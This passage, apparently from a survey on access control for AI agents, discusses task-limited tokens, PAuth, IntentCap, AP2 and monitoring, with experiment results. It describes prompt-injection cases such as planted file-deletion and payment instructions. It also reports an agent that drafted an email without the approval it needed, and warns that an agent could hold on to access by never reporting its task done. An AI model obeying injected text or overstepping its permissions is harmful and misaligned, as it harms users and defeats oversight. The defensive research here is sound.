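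Three components apply the policy. An authorisation service looks up the task and finds its policy. A token service writes the policy into a signed, short-lived token. Enforcement points in front of the tools check the token and refuse any request outside the policy. The lookup works only for tasks listed in advance, so new kinds of task need another way to determine permissions.

The pairs leave out some of what Thomas and Sandhu included. The pair (payment service, charge) does not limit the amount, the recipient or the number of charges, so the assistant could pay the hotel twice unless the permission also had a usage count of one.

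Ending the permission with the task is also hard. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. A one-hour token outlasts a quick booking but expires too soon if the hotel takes two hours to confirm. Someone has to decide when the task is over. If the agent decides, it could keep its access by never reporting that the task is done. It would be safer for the service to end the permission after an event it can observe, such as a confirmed booking, with a time limit in case that event never happens.

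### An instruction to delete a file

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a file called report.txt, and the file contains a planted instruction to delete it. The model follows the instruction and asks the file service to delete report.txt. If the assistant holds a broad token, the service confirms that the token is valid and deletes the file. Under a task limit, the assistant's policy contains only the pair (report.txt, read). The limit doesn't stop the model from following the planted instruction, but the service refuses the request because (report.txt, delete) is not in the policy.

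*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) uses this example to separate two events, where q is the model's request and I is the set of requests the task permits. Compromise (C = 1) means the model picks an action outside the task, so q ∉ I. Harmful execution (H = 1) means C = 1 and the service executes q. Otherwise each is 0. For a given request, an access rule can change H but not C.

Many tests of agents report a single attack success rate, which does not show whether the model resisted the attack or a rule blocked it. Comparing two access rules in separate runs is also unreliable, because a model's choices vary by chance. The model might ask to delete a file under one rule and make a harmless request to read it under the other, which would make the second rule look safer by luck. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded one request from the model and replayed it under each rule with the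 same action, resource and values, restoring the service to the same state before each replay.

The experiment used 128 scenarios, with eight variations for each combination of four kinds of tool (files, calendars, email and payments) and four attacker goals (destroying data, disclosing it, causing an effect outside the system and gaining more authority). Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each went through every scenario ten times. In each run, the model fetched the material for its task, read it along with the planted instruction, and chose its next action.

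Hagverdiyev replayed that choice under four arrangements: a broad bearer token, a token limited to the task, the same limit combined with DPoP, and the same limit checked by a separate program called Open Policy Agent. If a service refused the request, the model received the refusal and could choose once more. The table gives the results in percent, with the task-limited token alone in the last column.

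| Model | Compromise | Harmful execution, broad token | Harmful execution, all three task limits | Safe next step after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.7 | 35.5 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 | 37.8 | 0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 36.7 | 0 | 78.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 10.4 | 0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 | 100 |

The zeros follow almost directly from the definitions. A harmful execution is an out-of-task request that the service carries out, and a service with a working task limit refuses all such requests. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result. The results confirm that the software worked, including that it refused no permitted requests.

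The other columns show that the models chose an action outside the task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions, and that the service with the broad token carried out 1,649 of these. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for example because the model named a calendar that did not exist. Crediting the task limit with stopping all 2,054 would therefore overstate its benefit by about a quarter. The two measures also rank the models differently, since Gemma 3 strayed from its task more often than Llama 3.1 but its choices did harm less often.

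"Compromise" is also a slightly misleading name, because the category includes ordinary mistakes. When Llama 3.1 requested the nonexistent calendar, it was listing events, as its user wanted, but got the calendar's name wrong, whereas the planted instruction had told it to share the calendar with a stranger.

The plain limit had already stopped all the harm, so DPoP and the separate program prevented no more. DPoP defends against stolen tokens, and nobody stole one in these runs.

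Replaying requests did not make the estimates more precise, although Hagverdiyev had hoped it would. Let X be 1 when the service with the broad token carries out a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the task limit. Because Y is always 0, Var(X − Y) = Var(X), whether or not both rules face the same requests. The replay still shows what each rule would have done with a particular choice.

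### What the experiment leaves open

The last column of the table may overstate how well agents recover. A next step counted as safe if the model either made a permitted request that succeeded or took no action. In the deletion example, Gemma 3 did nothing after the refusal, which counted as safe even if the user never got a summary. In an email scenario, Llama 3.2 went back to searching the right mailbox, which is much more useful. None of the steps after a refusal did any harm, but the main experiment did not measure whether the models finished their tasks.

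Hagverdiyev did measure task completion in a small additional test on six tasks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attacks for agents that use tools such as email and banking. The test used only Llama 3.2 3B. By the benchmark's scoring, attacks with planted instructions succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and in none of 24 under task limits. In those runs, the model completed the user's task 5 times under broad permissions and 6 times under task limits. Without an attack, it completed the task in 9 of 24 runs under either rule.

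These results agree with the main experiment but add little to it. The model often failed at the work itself, so its runs are weak evidence about whether task limits get in the way. In 16 of the 48 attacked runs, it never got as far as reading the planted instruction.

Two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made 487 valid decisions in the attacked scenarios and never chose an action outside the task, so the experiment could not show what a limit would add for them. But the planted instructions were simple, and He and colleagues often succeeded against GPT-5.4 by combining prompt injection with a false story. Capable models therefore still need a limit that does not depend on their judgement.

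The experiment also started from correct permissions, which people had written for every scenario. In ordinary use, an assistant starts from a request such as "book me a trip to Lisbon", and someone or something has to derive the permissions from it. If those permissions are wrong, the service will enforce them anyway.

### Harm within the permitted scope

The experiment counted only actions outside the task. But during development, Hagverdiyev saw a model repeat a legitimate payment. The task limit let the second payment through because it used the same permitted action and resource as the first. The usage counts of 1997 address this problem. Hagverdiyev later tried a rule that kept count, but no run reached the count limit, so the trial gave no evidence on how much counting helps.

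*AgentDojo* tests a similar defence, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside material. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. It worked well because many of the users' tasks required only reading, while the attackers needed to send or change something. In 17 percent of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

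For example, if the traveller asks her assistant to forward a flight confirmation to the hotel, it needs permission to read her email and send a message. An attacker who injects an instruction could use the same two permissions to make the assistant send a private letter to a stranger. A narrower policy would let the assistant read only that confirmation and write only to the hotel's address. A policy that specifies only "email, send" leaves far more room for harm than one that names the recipient.

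Some attacks use only actions that the task permits, however detailed the permissions are. *AgentDojo* gives the example of a hotel listing with an injected instruction that makes the model always recommend that hotel. The assistant reads listings and recommends one, as its user asked, but the attacker has determined which one.

The benchmark's designers also warn that an injected instruction could stay in an agent's memory until a later task gives the agent the tools to carry it out. Ending the first task's permissions does not prevent this. The harness would also have to clear the agent's working memory between tasks, which would be somewhat inconvenient for the traveller if she wanted her assistant to remember earlier trips.

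### Task limits against the five identity threats

Task limits help most against privilege escalation, because they block the use of authority outside the task, whatever led the agent to attempt it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a check that compares each action with a plan made from the user's request. When planted instructions hijacked an agent mid-task, the check caught 76.2 percent of the malicious actions, at a setting that flagged 5 percent of honest ones. It probably missed some because the plans often didn't specify values such as recipients.

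The limit must also stay within the rights of whoever sets the task. If an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks an agent to list everyone's, the task needs the personnel database, and a limit based only on the request would let the agent read it. Noyan's system avoids this by granting a permission only when both the department's rules and the task call for it. Roles therefore remain useful for setting the maximum permissions a task can receive.

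How much a task limit helps against impersonation depends on what the impostor has taken. If it is a credential, the limit reduces the damage. The thieves could not have exported all of Cloudflare's support cases with a token that only let Drift pass on one website visitor's message. But they were inside Drift's cloud environment, so they might have been able to request new tokens in Drift's name.

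A task limit does not help if the impostor poses as the agent's principal. When the false Chris told Ash to delete its files, deleting them became the task. Shavit simulated this kind of takeover by using *AgentDojo*'s records to build long sessions for twelve invented users, then switching partway through to another user's tasks. Given one action by the newcomer and one from an honest session, the check would rate the newcomer's as more suspicious 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Each of the newcomer's requests produced a new plan, and the actions that followed fitted that plan.

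A task limit does not expose other forms of identity forgery either, but it reduces what the forger can reach. A hotel agent that lies about its skills may still get the job, though it receives only the data and money for one booking. The limit does not stop it from doing that job badly. In Li and colleagues' test of hidden abilities, the dishonest agent did its damage by returning made-up answers, which required no access beyond its task.

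Task limits do not stop a Sybil attack on a vote, because each of the hotel owner's 21 agents has the task of casting one vote and stays within it. A limit does help when many agents share one task and the limit applies to the whole task. If the traveller's 1,200-euro limit covers the trip, a booking agent that splits into ten subagents cannot spend more, because all ten draw on the same sum. For this to work, the payment service has to keep a single running total for the trip.

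How well task-aware access control resists intent deception depends largely on who describes the task. In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, an outside agent asked about a home buyer's retirement plans, supposedly to find suitable homes. This cover story would have failed if the buyer's own side had limited the data for the task to price, size and location, and software outside the model had enforced the limit. But if the party that wants access also describes the task, it can lie about the task too. Fleming and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could word its task to obtain an overly broad policy.

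Limiting permission to one task also doesn't erase information already shared. The hotel needs the traveller's passport number for check-in, so even a perfect policy would let the hotel have it. After she checks out, the hotel may no longer request the number, but it still has its copy.

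## Working out what a task permits from a request in plain language

Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to "send Bob $100". She has allowed one payment of $100 to Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that under OAuth her bank can only ask her whether the assistant may make transfers. If she agrees, the permission does not include the recipient, the amount or the limit of one payment.

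Narrower scopes, such as "transfers up to $500", help only a little. The bank would need a different scope for every combination of payee and amount, and some amounts are not yet known when the user makes the request. If she asks the assistant to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, the amount depends on the balance the card company later reports. Rich Authorization Requests can specify exact values, but only those already known, so a long task would need a new permission at almost every step.

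Hagverdiyev's tests of task limits avoided this problem because people wrote the permissions. Noyan argues that software can compute them from the text of a task, but Noyan's own limits sometimes left out a permission the agent needed. Two designs from 2026, PAuth and IntentCap, try to translate requests into permissions more exactly.

### PAuth: checking each call against the request

Sharma and colleagues designed PAuth so that submitting a task authorises exactly the steps it requires. They use "access control" in a narrow sense, for standing limits that apply to every task, such as a $500 cap on each payment. They use "authorisation" for what this user delegated for this task. If she asks for a $100 payment, the cap would let the agent pay $499, but she never authorised that. The cap is still useful, for instance to block a $1,000 payment if she types an extra zero.

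Sharma and colleagues' main example is a user's request to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if that balance exceeds $1,000. She signs the text, which prevents the agent from altering it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software analyzes this program, which the bank never runs, and extracts a description of the calls the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this description a "slice". Chase's slice contains one transfer to her Citi card, for a quarter of the card balance, if that balance exceeds $1,000.

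The agent then asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the number and how Citi produced it. When the agent asks Chase to transfer $300, it attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, the condition and the arithmetic, then makes the payment. If a hijacked agent asks for $301 or names another payee, the call does not match the slice, and Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent cannot invent a balance because it cannot sign for Citi. If the bank's model fails to produce a valid program after two retries, every call requires the user's approval.

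Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping, nearly all adapted from *AgentDojo*. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out a value or pointed to a file or message for it, so PAuth asked the user. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include every value, all 100 ran without interruption. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition, and PAuth referred every one to the user.

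The 634 refusals are unsurprising, because an exact comparison with a correct rule must catch a changed amount. The more informative result is that GPT-4.1 translated all 100 rewritten tasks correctly, which two of the researchers confirmed by hand. But the rewriting made the tasks much easier. One original request was to invite a new colleague and add her to "the necessary channels", while the rewritten version gives her name, her email address and both channels. The 71 percent is a better guide to ordinary use, though it may still be too high if people write less carefully than benchmark designers.

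Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will almost always lead to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong payment, since a wrong rule would have to match a wrong call by chance. Their argument is less convincing when the agent and the bank use similar models, because both may misread a request in the same way. If "pay Bob back for dinner" means half the bill and both models take it to mean the whole bill, a payment for the whole bill will go through.

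A user also does not see how the bank's model interprets her words. In one test task, she asks to refund the 10.00 she just got "from my friend". The slice permits a payment to the sender of the first matching transfer among her recent transactions. If two people had each sent her 10.00, the money could go to the wrong one without her being asked which she meant.

PAuth requires every service to read the whole task, so if a request mentions both a hotel and a clinic, each learns about the other. Sharma and colleagues accept this because a service cannot check a call against a task it cannot read. Each service also pays for its own translation of the task, which costs an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model and the kind of task. Services must also install the software or rely on a trusted intermediary to check calls for them.

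### IntentCap: checking where each value came from

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe IntentCap in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. The system runs on the agent's side and checks who or what supplied each part of a request.

In one example, a user selects two PDF files and asks an agent to copy the tables into spreadsheets, then report the results as one new entry in a named project on GitHub. The PDFs should determine the figures in the entry but not which project it goes to. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's project, an ordinary permission to create entries would let the agent post there. The agent could also post to the wrong project by accident if it mistakes a table heading for the project's name.

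IntentCap distinguishes four sources of authority, and none may fill a field that belongs to another.

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | The goal, selected items, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the project's name |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract the tables, save them, report |
| Tool definitions | The form of a request and the scope of its credential | How to create an entry on GitHub |
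| The runtime environment | Values the agent observes, such as file contents | The figures in the tables |

A language model proposes a short-lived permission, called a lease, for one operation. A fixed program then accepts or refuses the lease before the operation runs. The proposal must show where in the user's request it copied the project's name from. An attacker's project isn't named in the request, so the program refuses the lease. The rule that rights only shrink applies to the model's proposals as well as to subagents, so the model may ask for less than the user allowed but never for more. The lease for the GitHub entry expires after one use.

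Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. In another test, its permissions covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 percent. When they merged only two sources, it wrongly accepted between 43 and 50 percent, depending on the pair.

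These results show that separating sources accounted for most of the defence's effect on these events. This is partly because the events were prompt injections, which typically use outside text to settle something that the user should decide. The attacks were also recorded, so they could not adapt to a new defence. Zheng and colleagues leave it to later work to test complete attacks and attackers who target the labelling of sources, and to measure the delay that the checks add.

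IntentCap also avoids part of the translation problem by taking the user's limits from structured parts of her message, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. With a plain sentence like "send Bob $100", something still has to work out which Bob she means. If the traveller pastes a hotel's email into her request and writes "pay this", the prototype treats the pasted text as ambiguous and does not let it supply the payee. This is safe, but she has to enter the details again. A PDF containing false figures can still get them into the right project, because it is allowed to supply figures.

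### When a model writes its own rules

Suppose the traveller's assistant reads a hotel's web page before writing its own permissions for the trip. The page contains a false statement that guests must give the booking software access to their whole inbox. The assistant therefore adds the inbox to its permissions, and every service enforces those permissions correctly. Surapani and colleagues call this a circularity, in which the model writes the rules that control it and anyone who manipulates the model can use the authorisation process to gain authority.

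The objection applies when the model reads untrusted text before it writes the rules and nothing else limits what it may write. PAuth addresses the first condition by having a separate model at each service do the translation. This model does not browse the web or open documents, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that no prompt injection can reach it. That seems slightly too strong, because the model also receives tool definitions from every connected service, and a dishonest service could write a misleading one.

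Untrusted text can also enter before the user signs. If she asks her agent to write to the third address in her contacts file, the agent may replace that phrase with the actual address. It highlights the change, but she has to notice if the address is wrong. Designs that divide the work between models also have trouble staying flexible during a task, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and the research behind them.

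A fixed checker, as in IntentCap, lets the model propose anything and limits what takes effect. No text can make the checker grant an exception. But it can confirm only that a proposal stays within what the user supplied, not that the user would want the result. It also rejects sensible values that the user never mentioned. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, twelve enforce their rules without relying on AI, twelve spare users most of the work of writing rules, and eleven define the rules formally. None does all three, and none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

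### Asking the user

Surapani and colleagues also suggest that the system could show the user a readable list of proposed permissions to approve, narrow or reject. This lets the user check the model's rules before they take effect, but it works only if she pays attention.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided whether to allow each action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money,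 sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because users put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came up. Protection was significantly weaker than when users decided on every action, but the difference from the model's review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewing model had referred all seven unrequested actions to users, but they still approved 46 percent of them.

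Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nobody had asked for the $12 travel insurance, but a person who agrees to buy it has authorised it. Letting the assistant read their private messages is harder to explain, yet 17 of the 23 people whose rules triggered the question did so. They may have been less careful than they would be at home because nothing real was at stake.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on asking the user frequent questions. The main alternative was review by a language model, which users could not always control. In one case, they set a permission in Claude to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request.

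Asking the user better questions might help. Surapani and colleagues recommend asking only about actions with serious consequences and showing the recipient, the data and the sources that influenced the request. In their example, text in a calendar invitation leads an assistant to try to email the user's salary to an outsider. A bare "allow this email?" would give the user little basis for deciding, but seeing that the idea came from the invitation gives her a good reason to refuse.

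### Templates and signed purchases

An organisation can also write permissions in advance for common tasks. A template for trips might let an assistant read a calendar, book one flight and one hotel, and spend up to an amount the traveller enters. People can check the template before any hostile text arrives. Surapani and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of flexibility, since some requests will fit no template. A template that covers most trips will also allow more than any single trip needs. If a model picks the template, a hostile web page may influence its choice, but the assistant can gain no more permissions than the broadest template allows.

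Software still has to determine which tools belong to each general category. Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending, and then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The bans missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others.

For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a linked Payment Mandate, which authorises payment for that purchase. The shopping agent drafts both. A "trusted surface", which must not use a language model, displays them for the user to sign. Fixed code at the merchant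 and the payment companies then checks them.

In AP2, a user who is present signs the final purchase, while a user who will be away signs conditions that the purchase the agent later signs must meet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but "close to the main stage" must first become something like a list of seating areas. The agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and she confirms it before leaving.

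AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore aims to limit the harm, but does not cover how the agent works out the user's wishes. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the mandates control what the agent carries out, but not how it reached the decision. If a hostile page steers the assistant to a worse hotel within the price limit, the purchase can still satisfy every check.

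The limits also have to be in the mandate. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present fills in no constraints. The user's protection then depends heavily on how carefully she reviews the final purchase.

Mandates work only if merchants and payment companies adopt the protocol, and they do not restrict what an agent reads. The current version does not specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, which the traveller's assistant would need to do when it hires a booking agent. Card companies face a similar problem, and the card-standards body EMVCo is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

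### "Sort out my travel"

The traveller might tell her assistant only to "sort out my travel". This request contains no destination, date or price, so PAuth would have almost nothing to compare a booking with and would refer nearly every important step to her. IntentCap would have no destination or approval to copy. With AP2, the agent could draft conditions for her to sign, but it would have to guess them. A template could at least supply ordinary limits.

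Her preferences could fill some of the gaps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between preferences that a system asks for and preferences that it predicts from context. Asking is safer when money is involved. If her last trip cost 2,000 euros, a system might predict that she would accept the same price again, but she has not agreed to it.

It seems best to let the assistant only read her calendar and look up prices at first, then have it propose one exact trip for her to sign. Sharma and colleagues expect PAuth to encourage this, because an agent that plans the whole task before acting needs fewer approvals. They compare such an agent to a secretary who thinks through a plan and asks the boss to sign off once. Deceptive web pages could still influence the proposal, and the assistant might reveal something from her calendar while looking up prices. But it could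 not spend anything before she had seen the flight, the hotel and the total price.

A clear request can also turn out to be incomplete. Suppose the traveller signs for a return flight and three nights, and the airline then moves her flight home to the following day, so she needs a fourth night. PAuth can handle this if her request included a condition such as "if my flight home moves, book another night for up to 150 euros". Otherwise it has to ask her. Under IntentCap, the lease cannot grow, so she has to authorise the extra night. In AP2, the merchant can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase.

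All of these solutions fail if the last room sells while she is on a plane. Many other systems handle changes worse. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

She could instead approve 200 euros in advance for unexpected costs. The assistant could then book the fourth night without asking her, but a dishonest hotel could claim the money by inventing a late-arrival fee. A safer rule would release the money only when the airline confirms the change in a signed message, which the hotel cannot forge. The assistant would still have to believe the hotel or wait for her answer if only the hotel could confirm the cost, such as a charge for a larger room because the one she booked has flooded.

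## Context-aware access control and checks that continue after login

Suppose a hotel runs an agent that has to read guest records to answer guests' questions. A task limit treats the 500th record of the evening the same as the first. With context-aware access control, the decision can also depend on the agent's recent behaviour, the sensitivity of the data or the origin of the instruction, all of which can change while the agent's identity and task stay the same. The record system might refuse the 500th record because the agent usually reads about thirty, require a clerk's approval for any record that contains a passport number, or refuse a record that the agent is trying to open only because of instructions in a stranger's email.

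Attribute-based access control allows rules about the circumstances of a request, such as the network address rule that kept the Drift thieves out of Okta's records. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, traces the next step to usage control (UCON), in which a system keeps deciding whether to allow access while it is in use, and the facts behind the decision can change. Zero-trust security later made repeated checks common, on the principle that a request from inside a company's own network deserves no extra trust.

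### Continuous authentication

A person's session usually ends when they log out, but an agent's task can run for days and pass through several companies without another login. *AI Identity* points out that a token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have gone, and that the services accepting it typically have no direct connection to the issuer. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol is a standard that lets the issuer notify those services as soon as it revokes a token or detects something odd in a session. The protocol only sends the notifications, so the problem still has to be detected by other means.

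Wang and colleagues propose detecting it through continuous authentication, which monitors an agent's behaviour, past interactions and progress on its task. When their environmental monitoring agent moves to confidential mapping, the system should verify its identity again and watch it especially closely, because it is moving from harmless to sensitive data.

The proposal combines two checks. Asking the agent to prove again that it holds its key can show that no other agent has replaced it. Monitoring its behaviour can suggest a problem even if the key is genuine, for example after a prompt injection. But unusual behaviour does not show who is responsible, so "authentication" is a slightly misleading name for the second check. The survey lists both ideas among the open challenges and tests neither.

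Continuing checks also have to cover actions already under way. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. If the agent's limits shrink before the order reaches the broker, the earlier approval is out of date, and a gateway in front of the broker should refuse the order. Shajari's software did this correctly in tests with a simulated broker. The tests covered one kind of trading system and did not measure how much harm such checks would prevent.

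### A model that judges risk and its own uncertainty

The task-based design by Fleming and colleagues looks up the permissions for a known task. For an unlisted task, a language model called the judge writes the permissions and decides whether a person should review them.

Each tool *s* has a risk score *ρ*(*s*), which the organisation sets based on how much damage misuse of the tool could do. The judge combines the scores of all the tools in the task, for instance by taking the highest, to get the task's risk *R*. It also estimates its own uncertainty *v* on a scale from 0 to 1. The request goes to a person if *R* is above one threshold or *v* is above another. Otherwise the system approves it automatically.

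The paper works through two cases with thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, a security agent asks to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 and restoring the backup 7.0, so the request's risk *R* is 9.5. The situation is new, so the uncertainty *v* is 0.75, and the request goes to an analyst. In the second, a business agent asks to count the day's sales leads and post the number in a chat channel. Its tools have risk scores of 3.0 and 2.0, its uncertainty is 0.10, and it gets permission immediately.

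Fleming and colleagues made up these scores to illustrate the design, and they report no experiment. Taking the highest score also misses risks that come from combining tools. For example, the business agent can read the names of potential customers and post messages. Neither permission is very dangerous alone, but together they let the agent leak the names.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the judge several times and measure how much its answers differ, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Fleming and colleagues leave it to later work to match the estimates to the judge's real error rate and to stop a malicious agent from wording its task to lower the scores. The risk scores are also fixed, so the design accounts for how sensitive a resource is but not for what an agent has been doing.

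### What tests of context-based rules have found

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) built an early tested system called Conseca. For each request, a language model writes a policy using only the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. Fixed code then enforces the policy. If Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy might let it send messages only from her address, only to colleagues and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything.

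An agent with no policy completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 office tasks. With Conseca it completed 12.0, about the same as the 12.2 it completed under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. Under a fixed policy that forbade every change, it completed none.

To test security, the researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked this except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy that forbade only deletion did not stop the forwarding. The test illustrates well how context can change the decision, but it used only one planted email, and the researchers wrote all the tasks themselves. The exception is also a weakness because, when it applies, anyone who can send an urgent email can give the agent orders.

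*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes information that helps with a decision from the authority to make it. A company directory may supply the address of a recipient the user has approved, but an instruction in a document to copy in someone else does not authorize the agent to add that person. Limiting the form of a source's answer does not enforce this separation. If a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is ready for release, a "yes" can still lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company.

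*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that enforces this separation. The gate allows an action only if the authority for its protected details, its exact effect and the decision to act all apply to that same action. Text that an attacker could have written may supply facts but not that authority. In 400 coding episodes, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions.

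Conseca checks each action on its own. Its successor, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes permission depend on what the agent has already done and read. For example, if a user wants to refund whoever sent her money last week, the agent must first list her transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in an amount that appears there.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, and tested whether Sapien's policies would still allow any sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On 949 attacks in *AgentDojo*, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent, depending on which model wrote the policies. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 percent. Another 212 attacks targeted longer tasks and were designed to misuse tools that those tasks needed. Sapien ruled out 65 percent of these,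 and the list ruled out 32 percent.

Most of the remaining attacks worked through content, such as false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write. Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 *AgentDojo* tasks than an agent with no policy. It was also much slower, averaging 66 to 144 seconds per task compared with 12 to 62.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a continuous check in *Attestation is All You Need*. Their system, AEGIS, watches agents on a shared computing cluster and compares their file access, network connections and use of programs with a profile of the task. It caught all four kinds of attack in every trial, typically after half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically leaked, which is little for a research dataset but enough for a password. AEGIS raised no alarm on 42 honest actions, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate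 could be as high as about 7 percent, even if those actions were typical and independent.

### A check in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a context-based check called auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions that could do real damage before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which may be routine if the code goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one. The check therefore looks up the destination first.

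The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, withholding these prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps most injected text away from the reviewer. In a test on real use by employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

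Vague requests seem to make this harder. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested the check with deliberately ambiguous requests, and it missed 81 percent of unauthorised actions and blocked about 20 percent of authorised ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because the test used an earlier version and the summary is second-hand.

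Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested whether five defences, including auto mode, would allow actions that a task did not need, including actions no agent had attempted. The defences differed widely in how much unneeded permission they left open. The results also changed with the model that made the decisions, and when the researchers repeated the same queries. An inconsistent check is risky if an agent can keep trying, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

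### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent sessions, of which 1 percent are hostile. Its monitoring catches 95 percent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It will catch 95 of the 100 hostile sessions, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 percent:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

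The result depends heavily on how common hostile behaviour is, which a service rarely knows. The table repeats the calculation for a rarer threat and for the error rates that Anthropic measured, each time for 10,000 sessions or actions.

| Share that is hostile or dangerous | Caught | Harmless ones flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
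| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |

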